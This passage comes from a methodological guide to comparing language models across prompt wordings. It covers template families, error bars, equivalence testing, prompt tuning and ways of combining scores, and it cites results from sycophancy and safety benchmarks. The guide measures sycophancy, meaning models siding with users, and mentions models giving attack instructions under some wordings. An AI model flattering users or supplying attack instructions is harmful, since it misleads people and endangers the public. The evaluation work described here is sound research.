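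Averaging over the 14 models reduces the standard error to about 5 points, but the result still depends on two prompts, and another two might give a different result. With 78 combinations of test and variation, about four would look significant by chance at a 5 per cent threshold, and the team worry that they may have picked out one of these.

A design this small can reveal a very large effect or suggest what to test next. It can't show that wording makes no difference, because its results would be mostly inconsistent whether or not wording mattered. The team found that scores on the sycophancy test usually changed more between wordings than between repeats of the same prompt. That comparison is fair only if both sets of scores average the same number of runs, since averages of four runs vary more than averages of 20.

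The hypothetical framing might also not count as a rewording. Agreeing with a user's view "for the sake of argument" is not flattery, so the framing may have changed what counts as sycophancy as well as how the models behaved.

### Are opinions less stable than knowledge?

Two studies each allow a rough comparison between more subjective and more factual questions. When Trhlik and colleagues changed the setting, choices changed significantly in 40 per cent of comparisons on subjective questions, such as which country has the more interesting culture, and in 31 per cent on the two questions with a factual basis, democracy and life expectancy. In Subasic and colleagues' study of judge prompts, rewording affected verdicts on open-ended quality more than verdicts on correctness.

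Both results suggest that individual answers are less stable when a question has no factual answer, but neither shows that comparisons between models are less stable too. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, the ranking of models changed only in the test of correctness.

### Is there a disposition to measure?

Some researchers take the instability as a sign that models have no lasting tendency to respond in a certain way. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that a model's *cultural alignment*, or how closely its answers match the values of a particular culture, varied greatly with the format of the questions. The paper therefore questions whether cultural alignment is a property of models at all. Kumar and colleagues similarly argue that, in many of their cases, a model's bias is "constructed anew in each discourse setting". If so, the claim that one model is more biased than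 another is meaningless unless the prompt is specified.

Trhlik and colleagues describe a model's preferences as a family of stances, one for each context. A person may be blunt with friends and tactful at work and still have a character. On this view, evaluators should report how the model behaves across a range of contexts rather than look for a single true value.

If a disposition depends on context, the same context should have a similar effect on new questions, whereas if there is no disposition, knowing the context shouldn't help to predict the answer. Some of the evidence favours a context-dependent disposition. In the country experiment, all five models leaned more towards poorer countries than their own average when writing a video script, and more towards richer ones when answering the bare question. But Hung's results on weight deletion have no such pattern across instruments,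 and the July project was too small to tell.

Before choosing between the interpretations, an evaluator needs to run the same wording several times to rule out chance as the cause of the differences. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating instability as a single phenomenon.

Knowing how consistent people are would also help. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) reports that models' answers to questions about values were less consistent than human survey data, where correlations between samples ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. But the human figures come from groups of people who answered the same questions, while the models' figures come from varied prompts. People's answers also depend on wording, as the "forbid" and "allow" experiment showed.

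In practice, an evaluator can treat framing and phrasing differently. Framings that might change the behaviour, such as the user's tone, become separate conditions with separate results. Within each condition, the evaluator assigns paraphrases at random. Here is an invented example, with the percentage of sycophantic replies:

| User's tone | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 | 30 |
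| Hopeful | 20 | 30 |
| Insistent | 60 | 30 |

Both models have an average sycophancy rate of 30 per cent, but A's rises when users are insistent and B's stays the same. Which is more sycophantic overall depends on how often each tone occurs in real use. If 90 per cent of users are neutral and 10 per cent are insistent, A's rate is 15 per cent and B's is still 30 per cent.

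## What does it show when a difference survives every wording?

If model A stays ahead of model B across a family of equivalent templates, no single template produced its lead. But the templates normally share an answer format, a scoring script and a set of test items, and any of these could still favour A.

### The argument and its premises

The conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The templates all set the same task.
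2. The assignment of templates has nothing to do with the content of the items.
3. The scoring is equally fair to both models.
4. The average gap over the family is clearly above zero.

If the templates set different tasks, A's lead may come from one task that suits it. If the evaluator publishes the templates, readers can check whether the tasks differ and whether any templates are near-copies.

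If one template is assigned the hardest items, the gap between the models under that template reflects the items as well as the wording. The overall gap is less affected, because both models answer every item in the same wording. A published table of assignments lets readers compare the items' subjects and correct answers across templates.

Unfair scoring is more dangerous, because changing the wording may not reveal it. Suppose that A and B answer the same questions correctly, but the scoring script can't parse 6 per cent of B's answers, all of them correct. If every template has the same format rule, A may lead by 6 points under all of them. Such errors can be much larger. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's replies to GSM8K, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 23 to 57 per cent. Evaluators should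 therefore read a sample of the answers that the script marked wrong for each model.

To judge whether the average gap is clearly above zero, we need an error bar that allows for the choice of wording. In the earlier example with 500 items and six templates, the standard error was 2.7 points. A 6-point lead would then be clearly above zero, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.7 to 11.3, but a 4-point lead would not, because its interval runs from −1.3 to 9.3.

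The argument can fail even when the average gap is clear, because a single template could produce the whole gap. If A leads by 24 points under one template and by nothing under the other five, its average lead is 4 points, and with enough items all four premises could still be true. The evaluator can check for this by leaving out each template in turn and recalculating the average. If the lead stays roughly the same size every time, the conclusion follows.

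### Four possible results

Suppose that an evaluator has run so many items that chance hardly matters. These are invented gaps, in points, under six templates:

| Result | Gap under each template | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Stable gap | 5, 4, 6, 5, 4, 6 | 5 |
| Same sign, varying size | 1, 9, 3, 8, 2, 7 | 5 |
| Changing sign | 14, −4, 11, −3, 9, 3 | 5 |
| No average gap | 6, −6, 5, −5, 4, −4 | 0 |

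With a stable gap, the evaluator can report that A leads by about 5 points under wordings of this kind.

When the gap keeps its sign but varies in size, A is the better model under all six wordings, but a single figure such as "5 points better" would be misleading, so the evaluator should give the range. In *Brittlebench*, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 was always ahead of GPT-5, but its lead ranged from 2.7 to 9.7 points.

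When the sign of the difference changes between wordings, A is better only on average, and the average gives each wording equal weight. If most real users write prompts like the second and fourth templates, B is the better choice for them. A company with one fixed prompt should test both models with that prompt. The evaluator can also look for a feature shared by the templates favouring B, such as their length, and then test on new items whether prompts with that feature favour B.

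An average gap of zero can result from large gaps that cancel, as in the last row, or from models doing equally well under every wording. The evaluator needs to publish the separate gaps so that readers can tell these cases apart. In a real test, one model may also be better, but the test was too small to detect it.

Model A can lead model B by the same margin under every template and still score lower than B when different laboratories test them with different templates. A is certain to come out ahead only if its lowest score across the templates is higher than B's highest.

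### Why the sign often changes by chance

With 500 items and one random template per item, the gap under each of six templates comes from only 83 or 84 items and has a standard error of about 5.9 points. Suppose that A's true lead is 4 points under every template. The chance that a particular template nevertheless puts B ahead is

Φ(−4 / 5.9) ≈ 25 per cent,

and the chance that at least one of the six does so is

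1 − 0.75⁶ ≈ 82 per cent.

An evaluator who required model A to lead under every template would therefore reject this real lead about four times out of five. The largest and smallest of the six gaps would typically be 15 points apart, even though the wording favours neither model. With this design, a lead can survive in the sense that the average gap is clear and doesn't depend on one template, but the six gaps are too noisy to serve as separate tests.

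A crossed design is better for this purpose because it measures each template's gap on all 500 items. The chance of at least one wrong sign falls to about 17 per cent, which is still too high for a single reversal to prove that the wording matters.

The evaluator can check whether the six gaps vary more than chance would explain. If the templates made no difference to the gap, random assignment would produce a standard deviation above 8.8 points only 5 per cent of the time. A larger value is evidence that the gap depends on the wording, which is called a model-by-wording interaction.

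A smaller value provides very little information. If the templates moved the gap by a typical 3 points, this test would detect it only about 12 per cent of the time, rising to about 27 per cent for a typical movement of 5 points.

### Testing for equivalence

Finding no significant variation across wordings does not show that wording had no effect. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can arise because there is no meaningful difference or because the study could not detect one. An evaluator can't tell which is the case from a test that misses a real 3-point interaction 88 per cent of the time.

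No statistical procedure can confirm that an effect is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, short of measuring every possible case. But researchers can rule out effects large enough to matter. The method is called *equivalence testing*, and an evaluator could apply it to wording in three steps:

1. Before running the models, choose a margin, which is the smallest change in the gap that would matter.
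2. Measure how much the gap changes between two wordings or groups of wordings.
3. Test whether the change is reliably above the lower limit of the margin and reliably below the upper limit. The wordings count as equivalent for this comparison only if both tests succeed.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the last step, called *two one-sided tests*. At the usual 5 per cent level, it amounts to checking that a 90 per cent confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the margin.

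Researchers have to choose the margin on grounds other than statistics. Studies of back pain use 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, because that is the point at which patients say they feel slightly better rather than the same. In model comparisons, the margin should at least be smaller than the lead. If model A leads by 5 points under one wording, and switching to another wording changes that lead by at most 3 points, A is still ahead.

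Take the family of six templates with two phrasings at three lengths. Suppose that A's lead differs by 0.5 points between the phrasings and the margin is 3 points either way. With the same invented values as before, the two designs give:

| Design | Standard error of the change | 90% interval | Inside ±3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random template per item | 4.8 | −7.4 to 8.4 | No |
| Crossed | 1.3 | −1.7 to 2.7 | Yes |

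An ordinary significance test would find no significant effect of phrasing in either row. Only the crossed design supports the claim that the effect is small, and only for these six templates. It supports this claim partly because every item appears under both phrasings, so differences between items cancel.

To plan such a test, an evaluator can adapt Singh's formula for the number of items, with one correction:

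n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × s / m)²,

where m is the margin and s is the standard deviation of the change on a single item. This gives an 80 per cent chance of success if the true change is zero. The original formula has 0.842 in place of 1.282, which gives only a 60 per cent chance, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. For two templates in the example, s is about 0.51, so a margin of 3 points takes about 2,500 items and a margin of 1 point takes about 22,000. If the true change isn't zero, the test needs more.

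A claim that two models are equally good needs the same care. Singh studied *compressed* models, which are shrunk to cost less to run and are often advertised as nearly as good as the original. None of the 16 claims in the audit stated a margin in advance. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems, but on 17.7 per cent of the problems only one of them was right. Singh calculates that it would take 2,730 problems to show that they were equivalent to within 2 points, but the corrected formula gives about 3,800.

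Some researchers report the tightest margin that their data support instead of choosing one, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. The tightest margin in the example would be 2.7 points for the crossed design and 8.4 for random assignment. Readers can then decide whether a change of that size would matter to them.

A wide margin makes equivalence easy to show. *NOLLI* (2026) gave models puzzles in English and Korean and found significant differences between the languages for four models. The differences were at most 4.8 points, so the study classed the results as "practically equivalent" under its margin of 10 points. That margin matched the width of the benchmark's difficulty bands, but it is too wide to rule out a difference that could erase a 4-point lead.

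The gap between the models also needs testing, not just their average score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside *scaffolds*, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting up a task or adding a second check. In one scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise. Across all six models, this scaffold lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. The 90 per cent interval ran from −1.4 to −0.3, well inside the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance. The effect was therefore statistically significant but too small to matter by that standard.

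Two of the models moved in opposite directions, however:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Safe answers, with critic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.2's lead | 6.4 points | −1.3 points |

The scaffold barely changed the average over the six models, but it reversed the order of these two. A change of wording could do the same, so an equivalence test on the average score doesn't rule out a reversal between two models.

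### What every template has in common

Comparing models across a template family doesn't test the effect of settings that stay the same throughout. These usually include the language, the answer format, the tools available to the model and the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. If one of these settings suits model A, it may give A a lead under every wording.

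The answer format can have a large effect. Gringras gave five models the same 70 questions about sycophancy in multiple-choice and open-ended form. These are the percentages of answers that did not simply side with the user:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.2's lead | 15.0 | −15.0 |

If the family had contained only multiple-choice templates, GPT-5.2 could easily have led under every one. The reversal may be partly due to scoring rather than format, since a script scored the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge scored the open-ended ones. With only 70 questions, each 15-point lead is also rather uncertain.

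Scaffolds can change the format without the evaluator noticing. In a *map-reduce* scaffold, the model divides a question into parts, works on them separately and combines the results. On the main 500-question sycophancy test, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the gap between them changed by 35.6 points.

One likely reason for such changes is that the separate parts usually lacked the multiple-choice options. Gringras put the options back in a follow-up on two other benchmarks, which measured bias and truthfulness. Four of the five models recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of what they had lost, but Llama 4 recovered nothing. The follow-up also told the model to consider the options, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of restoring them.

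Templates can also share an omission. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, asked models to recommend one of five actions, such as shipping or delaying, for 50 real changes to products and policies. The original prompt did not define the actions. The researchers then added definitions and some advice against hedging:

| Model | Original prompt | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with extra training | 62% | 78% |
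| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% |

Qwen, which the researchers had trained further, beat all three commercial models by statistically significant margins under the original prompt. When the prompt included the definitions, none of the differences was significant. Qwen might well have led under six paraphrases of the original prompt, all without definitions. An evaluator would then have found that its lead survived every wording, although much of that lead depended on the definitions being missing.

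The second column doesn't prove that the models are equally good either. Qwen still scored 12 points higher than GPT-5.2, and Khedar and colleagues acknowledge that 50 cases are too few to establish equivalence.

Training on the test items is another explanation that a template family can't rule out. If A was trained on the questions and answers, it may reproduce the answers whatever instructions surround the questions. The evaluator needs new or private items to check this.

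Finally, the test may not measure the ability the evaluator has in mind. Multiple-choice options can contain clues to the right answer, and a model good at using these clues could lead under every wording without knowing more about the subject. If the evaluator wants to claim that A knows more science, not just that it does better on this test, other kinds of science test would be better evidence than more paraphrases.

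### The same prompt for both models, or the best prompt for each?

Shared templates work for comparing models under the same instructions, but a company that will tune a prompt for whichever model it buys needs to compare the models at their best. That requires elicitation, or finding the prompts that get the best performance from each model, which introduces its own source of error.

An evaluator who tries many prompts on the same items will tend to choose one that was lucky on those items. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes failing to use separate items for tuning and for the final result as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It suggests dividing a test into three sets that don't overlap:

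- 2 to 5 items for trying things out by hand;
- 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning the prompts and settings;
- 20 to 30 per cent for the final result, which the evaluator shouldn't look at while tuning.

On a 500-item test, this leaves only 100 to 150 items for the final comparison. In the earlier example, the standard error of the gap for a fixed choice of prompts would rise from 2.4 points to between 4.4 and 5.4. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a very large test can reserve a larger share for the final comparison.

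Evaluators should also record which prompts and settings they tried and why they dropped any, and spend the same effort on each model.

Even with a careful search, the best prompt can be hard to identify. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ran 20 prompts on three small open models and ranked the prompts by score. They repeated this on five random samples of test questions. These are some of the results with 200 questions per sample:

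| Model | Test | Average Spearman correlation between rankings | Different top prompts in five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | GSM8K | 0.91 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.86 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 0.60 | 5 |

The prompt rankings for Phi and Qwen agreed well overall, but the top-ranked prompt still changed. Bad prompts consistently came near the bottom, while several good ones had such similar scores that the choice of questions decided which came first. The prompts differed in their advice about reasoning and their output rules, so they were more varied than a template family. Strictly equivalent templates might be even harder to separate.

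Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest average score minus one standard error, which favours prompts with steady results. In their own tests, this method did better than choosing the highest average in 6 of 18 settings, worse in 4 and equally well in 8. These results are weak evidence for the method, although the largest improvement, from 23 to 31 per cent, came with only 50 questions, where luck affects scores most.

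If several prompts are nearly tied, picking the wrong one may reduce accuracy only slightly. The problem mainly affects people who want to claim that a particular prompt is the best, or who compare two models by their highest scores without checking those scores on new items.

### Average, worst and best scores

Evaluators who run a whole family of templates still have to decide how to combine the results. Here is an invented example with three templates, in per cent:

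| Model | P | Q | R | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 90 |
| B | 76 | 75 | 74 | 75 | 74 | 76 |

Model A has the higher best score, but model B has the higher average and the higher worst score. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend using the best score when a developer will build a model into one product with a fixed prompt, and the average when a company is presenting a new model. In their experiments, the top three models under a benchmark's original instructions usually differed from the top three by either measure.

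For products in which users write many kinds of prompt, they propose a combined score, with the scores written as fractions:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average)).

The part in brackets penalises a model whose best score is far above its average. In the example, A gets 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 and B gets 0.76 × 0.99 = 0.75, so B ranks higher.

When there are many templates, this formula can lower a model's combined score even though the model has improved. Suppose a model averages 60 per cent over 100 templates and its best score is 80 per cent, which gives a combined score of 0.64. If its best score rises to 95 per cent and its other scores stay the same, the combined score falls to 0.62, and the model is more likely to lose the comparison. Reporting the average and the best score separately is simpler.

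Chance also affects best and worst scores more than it affects averages. Suppose a model's true score is 80 per cent under all six templates, and each template gets 83 or 84 items. On average, its best template will appear to score about 86 per cent and its worst about 74. Adding templates makes this worse because it creates more chances for an extreme result.

Using one random template per item works well for estimating the average score across templates, but poorly for finding the best or worst template. Mizrahi and colleagues used random paraphrases to estimate the OpenAI models' average scores, repeating the process 20 times. To estimate the best scores, they had to search separately for each model's best paraphrase. They advise developers who choose a paraphrase this way to check it on new items.

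In official guidance, the choice of measure depends on the evaluator's purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft lists comparability as a design principle and discusses improving a model's performance during testing. It also notes that assessments of serious risks may focus on the best or worst case.

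In a test for dangerous abilities, the model's highest score across wordings represents the greatest risk to the public. If a model gives working instructions for an attack under one wording in six, its low average score does little to show that it is safe.

The draft also warns that differences in prompt format "may introduce random or systematic variations" that the statistical analysis doesn't cover. In their comment on the draft, Princeton University researchers want evaluators to measure this variation and report how performance changes when they reword the prompts. The researchers think sensitivity to wording is more widespread than the draft suggests, partly because of their own work on agents.

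### Reporting the result

A good report of a comparison states how the evaluator chose and assigned the wordings, how large the gap was, how uncertain it is and which settings stayed the same. The templates, the gap under each one and the scores for every item can go in an appendix or a data file, so that other people can check the premises. In the main text, one sentence can cover the essentials:

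> We asked both models the same 500 science questions, choosing one of six equivalent wordings at random for each question and giving both models that wording. Model A scored 6 points higher than model B (95 per cent interval 0.7 to 11.3, allowing for the choice of wordings). Its lead stayed between 4 and 8 points whichever wording we left out, but we did not vary the language, answer format, system prompt or scoring.
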